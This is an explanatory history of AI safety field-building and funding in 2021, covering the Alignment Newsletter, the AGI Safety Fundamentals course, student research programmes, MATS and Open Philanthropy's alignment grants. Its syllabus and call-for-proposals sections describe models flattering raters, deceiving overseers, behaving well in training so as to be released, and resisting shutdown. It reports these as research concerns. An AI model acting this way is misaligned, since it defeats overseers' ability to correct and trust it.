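# AI safety field-building and funding in 2021: the AGI Safety Fundamentals course and the grantmakers

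## What field-building meant, and how newcomers learned about alignment before 2021

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence. AI alignment is the part concerned with making AI systems try to do what their designers intend, even when the systems are more capable than the designers. This is difficult because developers train a system towards a target they can measure, which rarely matches what they want. For example, a model rewarded when people approve of its answers may learn to flatter them. Much of the field's worry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do, because its overseers might not notice such a mismatch in time to correct it.

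Few people worked on AI safety for a living in 2021. The nearest careful headcount is for the following year. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) gives about 300 full-time equivalents in technical research in 2022 and another 100 in governance, policy and similar work. The count came from listing the known organisations, estimating each one's research staff from team pages, publications and LinkedIn, and adding a tally of independent researchers. The low and high guesses for each organisation add up to a range of 140 to 761 people. Figures for earlier years are even less reliable. The 2025 update assumes that every organisation has had its present staff since its founding, which gives more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, whereas the 2022 version gave fewer than 50. Rough guesses from the period itself were about 50 full-time technical researchers in 2020 and fewer than 100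 in 2021.

Many of these people, and most of their money, came through effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), by 80,000 Hours, the movement's main careers-advice charity, estimates that about 430 of some 2,300 highly engaged members were working on AI in 2019. The 430 figure is a survey percentage multiplied by an estimated membership, and respondents could name several causes, so it is not a count of full-time staff. The charity also estimated that the movement spent about $40 million a year on AI risk, a tenth of its giving. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of $9 million for the whole field in 2017.

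Three funders mattered most. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest, and its money came mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Long-Term Future Fund, a pooled fund within EA Funds, made mostly small grants to people and projects. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2021 grant rounds.

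### People or money

Field-building is work that increases the number, skill and connections of the people in a field, as distinct from doing the field's research. Newcomers have to find the literature, understand it, and learn to do research, and help with one of these may not help with the others. A digest of new papers is little use to readers who don't know the vocabulary. A discussion group can teach the vocabulary, but its members may still be unable to design an experiment, which people mostly learn by working on a project under someone who has done it before.

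The case for spending on such work in 2021 was that the field had more money than its people could use. In July, 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) made this argument for the effective altruism movement as a whole. Donors had committed about $46 billion, and that total had grown by roughly 37% a year since 2015, while the number of engaged members had recently grown by 10–20% a year. The article illustrated the gap with round numbers. If the movement had 7,500 members and donors needed to employ 30% of them at $100,000 each, the payroll would be $225 million a year. A $50 billion fund could pay out 2% a year indefinitely, or $1 billion, which would leave $775 million a year with nobody to spend it on. The same calculation for 2015 left $125 million a year.

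On this account, the movement lacked people who could think up large projects, run them, or judge other people's proposals. 80,000 Hours valued one more well-suited person in such a role at no less than $3 million a year in donations, and often over $10 million. AI safety was harder to fund than biosecurity, because biosecurity already had a conventional profession that donors could support, while AI safety had no existing community to absorb the money.

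80,000 Hours called all these figures "extremely rough", and $16.5 billion of the $46 billion was the paper wealth of the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Without FTX, the same calculation still gives a surplus of about $370 million a year. The argument is weaker where it infers available budgets from wealth. Donors were giving away only about 1% of their committed capital each year, and money they plan to give later can't pay researchers now. The sums also cover every cause in the movement, so they show little about the balance within AI safety.

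*How to turn money into AI safety*, a 2021 essay on the discussion site LessWrong, argued that the field was short of advanced training, research groups to employ those who had it, and ways to vet work without distorting it, rather than talented people. If people were the bottleneck, capable applicants should have had little trouble finding work, but one commenter knew at least two talented people who had tried to enter the field and found too few openings. One of them was among the top machine learning students in France. Two cases are weak evidence, and another commenter proposed a better test, a survey asking people who cared about alignment but worked on something else why they did so.

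In the discussion under *How to turn money into AI safety*, an independent researcher also offered a reason why the training did not exist. Everyone said they wanted textbooks and courses, the researcher wrote, but grants and jobs went to people with research to show, so spending time on teaching materials put a career at risk. Another commenter doubted that a standard curriculum was desirable at all, because nobody yet knew how to frame the alignment problem. A shared syllabus might fix newcomers on one framing when the field needed many people looking in different directions.

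The balance between people and money has shifted since. In 2023 *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* reported, mostly from conversations with grantmakers, that promising applications had begun to exceed the available funding within the previous month or two, and that grants for training junior people now made much less sense. In May 2026 a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, again described a shortage of staff. It said Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion in AI grants that year and needed more people to investigate them. A commenter named five organisations that they said could each use another $10 million. The reply was that good groups can be short of money because Coefficient Giving lacks the staff to re-examine them often, or because further grants would fall below its bar.

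Even where the 2021 argument holds, it applies only to research leaders, managers and grantmakers, who were the people in short supply. A programme for beginners could produce them only after some years, if at all.

### Learning without a course

In 2020 the usual advice to a beginner was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post and discuss their work. The forum had no set reading order. Important arguments were mixed in with half-formed ideas, and beginners had no way to tell them apart or to know what background a given post required. People could spend months or years working out their own understanding of the field from scratch. Some researchers who had entered the field this way thought the existing material was good enough for anyone serious. They may have been right about people like themselves, but the people who had given up were no longer around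 to give their view.

The other standard advice was to talk to a researcher. A half-hour call could clear up what a week of reading had not, but researchers had to explain the same basic ideas and recommend the same few posts to each new person. The advice also favoured confident people, because many beginners never asked for a call, either for fear of looking foolish in front of an expert or because they did not think they were worth the expert's time.

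Only a few places had local reading groups. In Cambridge, England, the one regular activity was a group that met to discuss a technical paper or blog post. Newcomers came, could not follow the discussion and did not return. Nobody had made clear whether they needed to know machine learning. The regulars also had large gaps in their knowledge, in different areas, and the more experienced among them kept going back over first principles. Attendance stayed low. In November 2020 one of the local organisers discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, who offered to put together a curriculum. It became the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. Most of the record of the earlier arrangements comes from the people who replaced them, who had reason to emphasise the faults, but the faults they describe are specific and include the failure of a group that one of them ran.

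### The Alignment Newsletter

Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018) was already a good tool for keeping up with new work. It began inside the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, where Shah was a PhD student. Someone at a seminar suggested that members take turns finding new papers for one another. Shah was already finding papers for himself and volunteered to do it for everyone. After nearly two months of internal editions, he sent the first public issue to himself and one test reader on 9 April 2018.

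The newsletter was meant to be weekly. Each issue opened with highlights that Shah most wanted researchers to know about, then covered other papers and posts by category. Each summary was credited to its writer, and many were followed by a separate opinion. Shah thought the opinions were probably the key feature, since the people who write a paper are most likely to overrate it. Every summary also went into a public spreadsheet, and he urged readers to think of the spreadsheet as the main product and the email as a list of changes to it. In the first year, an issue took 15 to 20 hours to produce, and most of that was Shah's time.

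Shah distinguished two kinds of summary. An advertisement states the problem and the result, so that readers can decide whether to open the paper. An explanation also gives the idea that makes the result work, without jargon, so that readers may not need to open the paper. Both kinds appear in issue 173, which Shah also released as a recording on the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*. The entry on a guide to alignment careers describes the advice as detailed and strongly recommends it, but includes none of it. The entry on DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, about how large a language model to train on a given computing budget, works through the reasoning. Training compute $C$ grows in proportion to the number of parameters $N$ times the amount of data $D$. If the best choices follow $N \propto C^a$ and $D \propto C^b$, then $a + b = 1$. The paper's experiments put $a$ near 0.5, so with ten times the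 compute, the best choice is a model about 3.2 times larger, trained on about 3.2 times as much data. Earlier work had put $a$ at 0.74, which implies a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data.

Over time Shah wrote more explanations and covered fewer papers. After one year the newsletter had 889 subscribers, and just over 50% opened a typical issue. By April 2021 it had 2,443 subscribers and an open rate of 39%, so opens had roughly doubled, from about 450 to about 950, without a publicity drive. The share of subscribers who clicked through to a link fell from 10–15% to 4%, which was around a hundred people in both years. Shah guessed that fuller summaries left readers with less need to read the originals, though he was also offering fewer links.

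It is less clear who these readers were. In 2019 Shah looked up 25 randomly chosen subscribers. Four belonged to the community concerned with existential risk, three were students, and six, the largest group, were researchers with no publicly visible interest in the subject. He could not trace five others. Shah wrote for technical safety researchers and assumed readers knew the field's jargon. A beginner could use the newsletter to find out about papers and what one careful reader thought of them, but would have needed to learn the background elsewhere.

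Shah acknowledged that he had grown more opinionated about what alignment researchers needed to know, and that by 2021 he was choosing articles partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of the problem. He said other researchers would probably have picked quite a different set, which made the newsletter a weaker overview of the field than it had once been. He warned readers not to treat selection as a verdict on anyone's work. He had also considered whether a whole field reading one digest might come to share a belief merely because the digest had repeated it, and thought this unlikely. He did not know what effect the newsletter had. In the first year he received a comment on the content perhaps once every three or four weeks. He inferred from readers' thanks that it was useful to them but could not say how, and two years later he was no more certain.

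The newsletter depended so heavily on Shah that it lasted only as long as he had the time and interest to write it. He had recruited extra contributors, but by April 2021 more than half of the nine had stopped writing summaries and the rest wrote few. The next 26 issues took about forty weeks. After issue 171, in January 2022, nothing appeared until July, although the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry recorded more than 2,600 subscribers that May. In issue 172 Shah apologised for the gap and wrote that he had been very busy and also "a bit tired of writing it". He intended to continue, though probably not every week. Issue 173, published on 21 July 2022, was the last. Shah seems never to have announced an end, and in April 2026 the Alignment Newsletter podcast feed still ended with that issue.

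Part of its work continues in *Import AI*, a newsletter that Shah had named as comparable and wished he had studied before starting his own. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes it in a similar format, summarising a paper and then explaining why the result matters. In 2025 he covered a study in which language models were more persuasive than paid human persuaders, and another on OpenAI models that resisted being shut down. Later issues have continued to summarise research, including proposals for using AI to train junior staff once entry-level jobs disappear. *Import AI* covers all of AI, however, so anyone who wants only the alignment papers has to pick them out.

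## The AGI Safety Fundamentals course and the student research programmes

The AGI Safety Fundamentals course, which began in 2021, taught beginners the vocabulary and arguments that Shah assumed readers of his newsletter already knew. Anyone who knew the course's fixed reading list well could lead a discussion group, so the organisers could easily add more groups. Research training was harder to expand because it needed mentors, and few people could mentor alignment research in 2021. The research programmes that grew up alongside the course depended on how much time those people would give.

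### How the course began

Ngo wrote the curriculum, and Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism group, ran the course. In its first trial, from January to March 2021, ten leaders of AI safety groups around the world met weekly for seven weeks in two cohorts of five. Ngo led one cohort. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies alignment, led the other. The group leaders took part partly to test the readings and partly to learn how to run such discussions themselves. Ngo revised the curriculum heavily afterwards.

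In late May, Erwan opened applications for a summer round, expecting about 50. The organisers' report on the round gives the number received as 268 in one place and 258 in another. Erwan thought lockdowns might explain some of the demand. EA Cambridge accepted 168 participants and found 28 facilitators, five of whom took two cohorts each.

Few of the facilitators were senior. By the organisers' rough classification, 11 had the background of a computer science undergraduate, 13 had machine learning skills but no doctorate, three had a doctorate in machine learning, and one was an established professional. Facilitators who answered a survey had read, on average, 68% of the core readings before the course started. The organisers expected a shortage of qualified facilitators to limit the next round, and offered each facilitator about $1,000.

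### A participant's weeks

The organisers ranked participants and facilitators by their estimated knowledge of AI safety, skill in machine learning and career stage. They then took 15 participants and three facilitators of similar rank at a time, and used a program to search their availability for three weekly slots that would each suit five participants and a facilitator. They grouped people by background to avoid the mixture of experts and beginners that had spoiled the reading group. The website that collected availability showed people in India only one hour of each day, so Erwan had to enter their times by hand.

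The round opened in mid-July with a talk by Ngo for people new to machine learning. Each week for the next seven weeks, participants did about two hours of reading and then met by video call for 90 minutes. Cohorts interested in policy switched to governance readings for the last three weeks. Some cohorts thrived, but a few lost all their participants. Researchers also gave five talks, which drew about 30 people each. Survey respondents reported spending 4.8 hours a week on the course.

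After the discussions, participants could spend about ten hours over four weeks on a project of their own, with a deadline set by the course. The organisers did not decide what the projects would involve until about week six, and many participants wanted more time or more help. Respondents rated the projects 6.55 out of 10, compared with 7.80 for the discussions, although many of the low scores came from people who had not finished a project. One participant wanted a 15-minute conversation about whether an idea was the right size, but the course had no mentors to give such advice.

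### The syllabus

Ngo's syllabus for the January 2022 round opened with an optional week on machine learning. Week 1 covered what AGI might be and when it might arrive. In one reading, the AI pioneer Rich Sutton argued that general methods that use computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that depend on human design. If so, people might build an AGI while knowing little about how it thinks. Another reading estimated how much computing power it would take to train a network as large as a human brain to do highly consequential work, and concluded that this would probably be feasible within four decades.

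Week 2 covered why such a system might have the wrong goals. Developers may fail to write a reward that captures what they want, which is the problem of outer alignment. Even with the right reward, the system may learn to pursue something else that happened to earn reward in training, which is the problem of inner alignment. The week ended with instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to keep itself running and acquire resources. Week 3 covered catastrophe scenarios based on these ideas, with readings on why a misaligned system might deceive its overseers and why AI progress might suddenly speed up.

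The next three weeks covered possible solutions. Week 4 was about how AI systems can learn from people by copying their actions, training on their ratings, or inferring their goals from what they do. These methods work poorly when a task is too hard for people to judge. Week 5 therefore covered ways to break hard tasks into parts that people can check, along with debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Week 6 introduced interpretability, which studies what happens inside neural networks, and MIRI's mathematical work on how an AI relates to the world around it. The final week of readings was on governance, and the projects followed.

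This order suits participants who accept each step of the argument. Someone who doubts weeks 1 to 3 has little reason to care about week 5, and the syllabus spent little time on the case against. In *Thread*, Clifford later asked people who had taken the course for their reflections. One had hoped for arguments on both sides of whether AI is an existential risk, but found few and did not change their mind much. Another worried that some of the approaches were out of date. Several were glad they had taken it, and one said they now knew the field's vocabulary and main threat scenarios well enough to place new facts among them. The organisers themselves had wondered, after the summer of 2021, whether a separate programme should weigh the arguments for and against.

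### What the participants reported

About 120 of the 168 participants (71%) attended at least three quarters of the discussions, a good rate for a free online course. One organiser later compared BlueDot's average completion rate of about 75% with roughly 20% for large courses that anyone can join, but EA Cambridge had chosen its participants from a larger group of applicants.

It is harder to tell whether the course changed anyone's career. By mid-November, 83 participants had completed the survey. On average, they put their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at 57.5% before the course and 68.0% after it. This is a rise of about ten percentage points, which the organisers' summary describes as a 10% increase.

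Half the participants did not answer, and people who enjoyed a course are more likely to fill in its feedback form. If the 85 who did not answer had not changed their minds, the average rise across all participants would be about five points, and it would be smaller if some of them had lost interest.

The respondents also gave both numbers in the same survey, after the course had ended. The organisers did this because applicants might exaggerate their commitment to get in. But people who liked the course may remember having been less committed beforehand than they were, and anyone asked for a "before" and an "after" on one form can see what the organisers hope to find.

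A starting figure of 57.5% also means that the participants were already leaning towards the field. Some would have moved further towards it over the summer without a course, and there was no comparison group to show how many. The 90 or 100 rejected applicants could have served as a rough comparison group, since the organisers suspected they had turned away good candidates for giving short answers on the form. Their report does not cover what those applicants did next.

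The same problems affect the answers about risk. Of the respondents, 42% had become more worried about AI, 5% had become less worried, 49% had not changed, and the rest were unsure. Some of the more worried said they now understood more ways things could go wrong, or had realised how few people were working on the problem. Their worry may reflect what they learned, but a syllabus that mostly presents the case for concern would tend to produce the same result. The course did help some people decide against the field. One participant, who had considered AI safety for five years, now felt much more certain that it was the wrong career.

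### Objections to the course

Some self-taught researchers saw no need for a course. The organisers conceded that a person willing to work through the original texts might well make a good researcher, and that the field had few places for large numbers of graduates to go next. But they replied that even very able people lose time compiling their own reading lists and may never find the most important texts. A public syllabus also makes it easier for outsiders to see what is missing from a field. Participants' comments support the point about time. One expected to have read most of the material eventually, but said the course had brought the best of it forward by months or years.

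Other critics feared that the course would spread the idea of AGI and lead more people to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. One of the organisers still considers that caution reasonable for the time, but he argued that most applicants wanted to work on safety, and that after ChatGPT put AGI in the news in late 2022, a course could add little to the attention it was getting. ChatGPT's release cannot justify a decision made in 2021, and applicants who want to work on safety may end up doing other work. The *About us* page of BlueDot Impact, which now runs the course, lists Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its alumni's employers. Both companies do safety research and also build some of the most capable AI systems, so the list does not resolve the dispute.

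### Summer research at Stanford and in Switzerland

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a collaboration between faculty and students, launched in May 2020. It covered global catastrophes, including pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Two professors, Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, taught a class on preventing human extinction, and students from Stanford's effective altruism group ran much of the rest. *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* (2021), written by one of these student organisers, describes an online conference with more than 1,000 attendees and a summer research programme with 70 participants. The organiser estimated that SERI ran a large majority of the world's existential-risk internships that year, partly because the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was unable to run its own.

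Open Philanthropy gave $210,000 for the 2021 stipends, or $3,000 each if it covered all 70 people. The money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that handles funds and administration for university groups. By June 2022, according to the EA Forum entry *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, SERI had received more than $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, $125,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $60,000 from EA Funds.

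The Long-Term Future Fund paid for a smaller programme in Switzerland, later known as CHERI, which planned to take up to ten students for six weeks in the summer of 2021. The fund manager who explained the grant liked the organisers' record of running events and thought there were too few such programmes. But the planning was at an early stage, the students still needed more advisers, and the manager did not know how many promising students at Swiss universities would not go to a competing programme instead. Demand was higher than expected, and CHERI opened to applicants from elsewhere in Europe.

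In 2022 SERI, CHERI and a similar programme in Cambridge asked their fellows the same questions at the start, middle and end of the summer. At the start, fellows gave themselves on average about an 80% chance of spending at least five years in work on existential risk, and by the end this had not measurably risen. Comparing answers given at different times avoids one weakness of the Cambridge course's survey, but it produced a less favourable result. The comparison could have missed an effect, because 80% leaves little room to rise and only 25 people's first and last answers could be matched. Fellows thought they had gained about as much research skill as they would have from an academic internship of the same length. They valued the contacts most. Those who took part entirely online finished with about four people they would ask for a career favour, compared with about ten for the others.

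CHERI's fellows started out less committed and changed their minds more, in both directions. The programme had about 80 applicants for 21 places, while SERI had about 325 for 33 and Cambridge about 650 for 24. One of CHERI's organisers said the difference was partly deliberate. They had advertised in Swiss university newsletters and taken a chance on students who were new to the subject, because a committed student could probably get a place somewhere else. This is a sensible way to seek counterfactual impact, meaning change that would not have happened without the programme, but it is also riskier. Four of CHERI's fellows ended the summer much less likely to enter the field.

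The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative still ran its *SERI Summer Fellowship* in 2025, in a narrower form that offered ten weeks of mentored research to Stanford students only.

### The first MATS scholars

In late 2021 SERI tried out the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme (MATS), for people who had finished something like the Cambridge course and wanted to do research. "Theory" meant reasoning about alignment from first principles rather than running experiments. SERI asked the course's facilitators to recommend promising participants, interviewed the people they recommended, and paid the ones it selected for ten hours of work a week over six weeks. Hubinger was the only mentor.

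The scholars worked through Hubinger's reading list. Each then wrote a clearer, extended version of an existing piece of research, usually an Alignment Forum post. SERI planned to publish 10 to 15 of these in December, and Hubinger used them to decide who would go on to two months of original research on problems from his own list. Rewriting a difficult post is an easy way to test whether someone has understood it, and the result may help other readers even if the writer goes no further. It is a poorer test of whether the writer can find new ideas. Because Hubinger was the only mentor, the programme also depended entirely on his view of which problems mattered.

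Open Philanthropy supported the first programme with three grants totalling $195,000 and the second cohort, in summer 2022, with $1,008,127. By then MATS had six mentors, because the organisers wanted to back several research agendas in case some failed. They expected applicants to know as much as a graduate of the Cambridge course. The programme began with four weeks of reading and a two-week trial project, followed by eight weeks of research in Berkeley, and those who completed everything received $22,000. The organisers regarded mentors' time as the main constraint and said they would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one.

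### The course and MATS since 2021

The course's organisers founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022 to concentrate on courses, according to *Announcing BlueDot Impact*. The most useful evidence on the course comes from that year's alignment round, which had 450 applications, made 342 offers and cost about £440 per student. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* compares what participants were doing when they applied with what they were doing in 2024. The number working roughly full-time on AI safety rose from 18 to 123, or 37% of the cohort. BlueDot estimated that 20 of the additional 105 would not have been in the field without the course, and that the course had helped the other 85 find good opportunities sooner or do better work.

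If those figures are right, the course cost about £7,500 for each additional person. This is stronger evidence than the 2021 survey because it counts jobs and takes its baseline from application forms. But BlueDot itself judged the number of additional people to be 20, based on people's earlier career plans and later survey answers, and there was still no comparison group. A simple before-and-after count would give 105 instead of 20.

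By late 2026, BlueDot Impact had a staff of 20, had raised $71 million, and had made $12.6 million in grants. It counted more than 10,000 people who had taken its courses, which now include biosecurity. Erwan, now its chief executive, said in an October 2026 BlueDot Impact podcast that two to three thousand people worked full-time on making AI go well, so most people who took the courses cannot be among them. Some may use what they learned in government or other jobs, but the 10,000 figure doesn't show how many joined the field.

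MATS grew more slowly because it needs mentors. It had 63 scholars and 20 mentors in the winter of 2023–24, according to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. For summer 2026, MATS received about 2,200 applications and made about 120 offers. A language model now screens out the weakest applications, and mentors rank the candidates who get through the later stages. The programme has also moved well beyond theory. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists interpretability, security and governance alongside alignment. Erwan has become a mentor too, and MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)* gives recruiting maths olympiad winners to AI safety as an example of what a fellow might try.

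In the 2024 survey reported in *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 49% of the former scholars who responded were working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI systems, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. However, 24% of the 2023–24 scholars said they might have done independent alignment research even without MATS, so the programme helped them more through mentorship than by recruiting them to the field. Respondents to a 2025 alumni survey most often credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills (32 people) and strengthening their résumés (30), ahead of professional connections (24). Successful alumni were more likely to reply, and the analysis treats the results as an upper bound on what the programme achieves. MATS also accepts only about one applicant in 18, so it would have many successful alumni even if it taught them very little.

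## Open Philanthropy's alignment grants and its call for proposals

Open Philanthropy paid for the stipends at Stanford and for the first MATS scholars, but it gave far more in 2021 to research organisations, professors and doctoral students. It gave some of these grants to institutions, whose staff chose the research, and others to individuals. In October it also published a list of research topics and invited anyone to propose projects on them.

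### Institutions and people

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley group where Shah had started his newsletter, received $11,955,246 over five years to expand its research and student training. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* dates the award to January 2021. Good Ventures is Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, which Open Philanthropy advised on what to fund. The award renewed Open Philanthropy's five-year grant of $5,555,550, which had helped launch the centre in 2016 under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy hoped then that an academic centre would help establish AI safety as a research field and make it easier for other researchers to take up. The renewal raised annual support from about $1.1 million to $2.4 million.

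Open Philanthropy also gave $9,420,000, in four grants, to Redwood Research, a new organisation working on alignment. All of it was general support, which Redwood could spend as it saw fit. Researchers with general support can drop a failing project without asking permission, but the funder has to trust their judgement. Trusting Redwood was a bigger risk than trusting CHAI, which had been running for more than four years. Open Philanthropy publicly explained the Redwood grants in only a few sentences and gave no reason for the amount.

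The Open Phil AI Fellowship supported doctoral students in machine learning for up to five years. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists five students in the 2021 class, chosen from more than 397 applicants, at a cost of about $1.3 million. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists four students and about $1 million, but profiles five. Open Philanthropy (2021) also announced four in its July newsletter, so a fifth student probably joined late. The class was smaller than those of 2020, which had ten fellows, and 2022, which had eleven.

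Fellows were free to decide which research would be most valuable. Collin Burns wanted to use language to control and interpret machine learning models, and Tan Zhi-Xuan worked on inferring people's goals and values. Jared Quincy Davis wanted to apply machine learning more widely to speed up technological progress, and his profile does not mention safety. Open Philanthropy was funding the fellows partly for what they might later choose to work on. It had selected for an interest in the long-term effects of AI, and it planned one or two gatherings a year where fellows could meet researchers who shared that interest.

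Percy Liang, a professor at Stanford, was a safer choice because he already had a research group. Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $1.5 million over three years for his work on AI safety and alignment. In 2017 it had given $1,337,600 over four years to support Liang and three graduate students, as one of several planned grants to leading AI researchers. It wanted technical progress, and also to bring in younger researchers and establish AI safety as a field. A well-known professor can help with both, because students who join the group for other reasons may come across AI safety there.

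Annual totals for such grants are misleading because Open Philanthropy lists the whole of a grant under the year of the award. The CHAI, fellowship and Stanford grants add about $14.8 million to the 2021 total, but if the recipients spent the money evenly, they would have used only about $3.2 million in each of the first three years. A list of new grants for 2022 would include nothing from the CHAI award, although CHAI would still have had about $2.4 million of it to spend that year. The listed amounts also change. Good Ventures updated the CHAI figure in April 2024, so 2021 totals calculated before and after the update could differ.

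### The reasoning behind the call

Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal ran the request for proposals. In August 2021 they asked readers of the Alignment Forum to comment on a draft of Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, which offered up to $750,000 per project and set a deadline of 1 December. Bergal posted the finished version on 28 October as *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (2021), with a separate document for each research direction. This version raised the limit to $1 million over two years and moved the deadline to 10 January 2022, which Open Philanthropy later extended by a week.

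In the final *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, Beckstead and Bergal wrote that later this century AI might plausibly do the vast majority of productive work more cheaply than people. They worried that systems more capable than humans would acquire goals nobody intended, and gain and keep power to pursue them. If such systems were cheaper or easier to build than safe ones, companies and militaries would have a reason to use them anyway.

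The call was about large neural networks, mainly about training them on human ratings. Beckstead and Bergal were concerned with two problems that the Cambridge course also covered. First, the ratings may be inadequate because people cannot judge what the system does. Second, the system may behave well throughout training but then, in a new situation, keep its abilities and pursue a different goal, a problem they called competent misgeneralization.

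A system that understands how its developers are training it could make either problem worse, by producing work that only looks good to the raters or by behaving well during training so that its developers release it. Better ratings would not expose a system that was behaving well in order to be released.

### The four research directions

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, wrote the research direction on measuring and forecasting risks. *Measuring and forecasting risks* defines a measurement as a reproducible quantity, which excludes theorems, thought experiments and single anecdotes. One suggested project would test how easily models learn to deceive their supervisors. Researchers would train models on ratings from hurried crowd workers, then have more careful people look for faults the workers missed. Repeating this with larger models would show whether a slightly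 more attentive supervisor can keep a much more powerful model in check. Steinhardt most valued projects that could measure how a problem grows with model size, but said that where only anecdotes existed, any systematic study would help. A well-designed project that looked for deception and found none would also be useful.

In a separate essay, *Measuring and forecasting risks from AI*, Steinhardt argued that further conceptual arguments would do little to persuade machine learning researchers who found these risks speculative, and that concrete examples of problems that got worse as models grew would be far more convincing. One objection is that some dangers will appear only when an AI system is clever enough to hide them. Steinhardt replied that researchers could study similar behaviour in advance, for instance by giving today's models weak supervisors to fool. This would show how deception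 develops, but a good score might not hold for a more capable system. Shah, who covered the call in *Alignment Newsletter #168* (2021), liked the direction but did not think such measurements could make him highly confident that a system was safe.

The direction on human feedback dealt with inadequate human ratings. In *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*, Cotra warned that a powerful model trained on a simple measure such as profit might maximise it by stealing. Human raters would punish obvious theft, but they might approve financial contracts too complicated for them to recognise as theft. If they rejected everything they did not understand, the model would be less useful, and its developers might lose out to competitors who trained on profit alone. Cotra therefore wanted ways for people to supervise work beyond their own expertise. In one example, raters who do not know a foreign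 language would have to train a model to translate it accurately. They might break the judgement into smaller questions, or use a second model to point out errors and contradictions.

Interpretability offered a way to find a wrong goal before it affected a system's behaviour. In *Interpretability*, Olah compared a trained network to a computer program available only as machine code. Programmers can find unexpected faults in ordinary software by reading it, and Olah wanted researchers to translate networks into algorithms that people could read. The long-term goal was to understand every part of one modern network. The closest anyone had come was with InceptionV1, an image classifier in which researchers had explained about 30% of the neurons. The largest single mechanism they had worked out had about 50,000 parameters, far fewer than a language model has. One suggested project was to find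 out whether larger networks have fewer neurons that respond to several unrelated things, since such neurons make a network hard to check. For example, if a neuron that responds to wheels, women and trees excites another that responds to cars, nurses and waterfalls, an auditor cannot easily tell whether the network associates women with nursing.

Owain Evans, an AI researcher, wrote the part of the call for proposals on truthful and honest AI. Evans called a system truthful if it avoids false statements, and honest if it asserts only what it believes. A system that believed the Earth was flat would be honest if it said so, and truthful but dishonest if it said the Earth was round to do better in a science quiz. If developers could rely on a system's answers, they could ask it about the consequences of its actions and use the answers when rating it. They might also ask how it would behave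 in situations not covered in training. One proposed experiment would train a model to translate German, Spanish and French into English and to answer questions honestly about the German and Spanish text, then test whether it was also honest about the French. The experiment is a simpler version of a problem in which people can check a system's honesty only on subjects they understand.

### Applications and awards

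Applicants sent a budget, a CV and a project description of two to five pages. They had to explain what they would do, what they hoped to learn, and how the result would help prevent the failures described in the call. The reviewers planned to reject the weaker proposals by late February, ask the remaining applicants questions or interview them, and decide by late March. Successful applicants had to send a three-page progress report every six months and a final report. The grants were not renewable, but Open Philanthropy said it might invite people who did outstanding work to apply for larger and longer grants.

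The awards followed in April 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* originally listed a total of $14,459,002. Open Philanthropy raised the figure to $15,700,072 in March 2024, and the May 2025 version of Good Ventures' document of the same name lists $16,604,737.

The May 2025 version names 24 recipients, all at universities or similar academic institutes except Peter Clark, who was at the Allen Institute for AI. The original list also had 24 names, but four of the people on it, including Gabriel Recchia and James Payor, had no institution. Later versions omit these four and add four professors. Neither list is described as complete, so the four may well have kept their grants, and the call probably funded more people outside academia than the latest list suggests.

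Of the 24 recipients, eight were in truthful and honest AI, seven in human feedback, six in interpretability, two in measuring risks, and one, Chelsea Finn of Stanford, in "Other". The low number for measurement is surprising, because Steinhardt had thought the area could absorb $10 million or more in high-quality projects. At the normal maximum of $1 million each, the two named recipients would have received at most $2 million. Either few people applied or few of their proposals were good enough, and the lists do not indicate which.

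### Objections to choosing the topics

A machine learning professor in 2021 might have had the skills to study alignment but no idea which projects would help, and the call supplied examples with a reason for each. It also let other researchers criticise Open Philanthropy's plans before it spent the money. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, written within days of the final call, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with most of Olah's plan but thought researchers should worry even less about whether their methods would work on large models. He argued that they almost never understood even a small part of a network well and should learn to do that first. He also doubted that neurons with several unrelated meanings could be avoided, since nobody expects a single transistor in a computer to have one clear meaning.

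Comments had less effect on the choice of directions, since Open Philanthropy was already unlikely to add or remove any when Beckstead and Bergal published the draft. One commenter asked whether a later call would cover research that applied equally well to systems not based on deep learning, where they thought much useful work lacked money. The reply was that the call was an experiment. Open Philanthropy was willing to hear suggestions and to fund projects that covered both kinds of system, but would judge them by how well they dealt with the problems of deep learning. The focus on deep learning was a reasonable bet in 2021, and the systems that have since caused most concern are large neural networks. The commenter's point still matters in a field with few funders, because researchers may abandon a subject that the largest funder leaves out.

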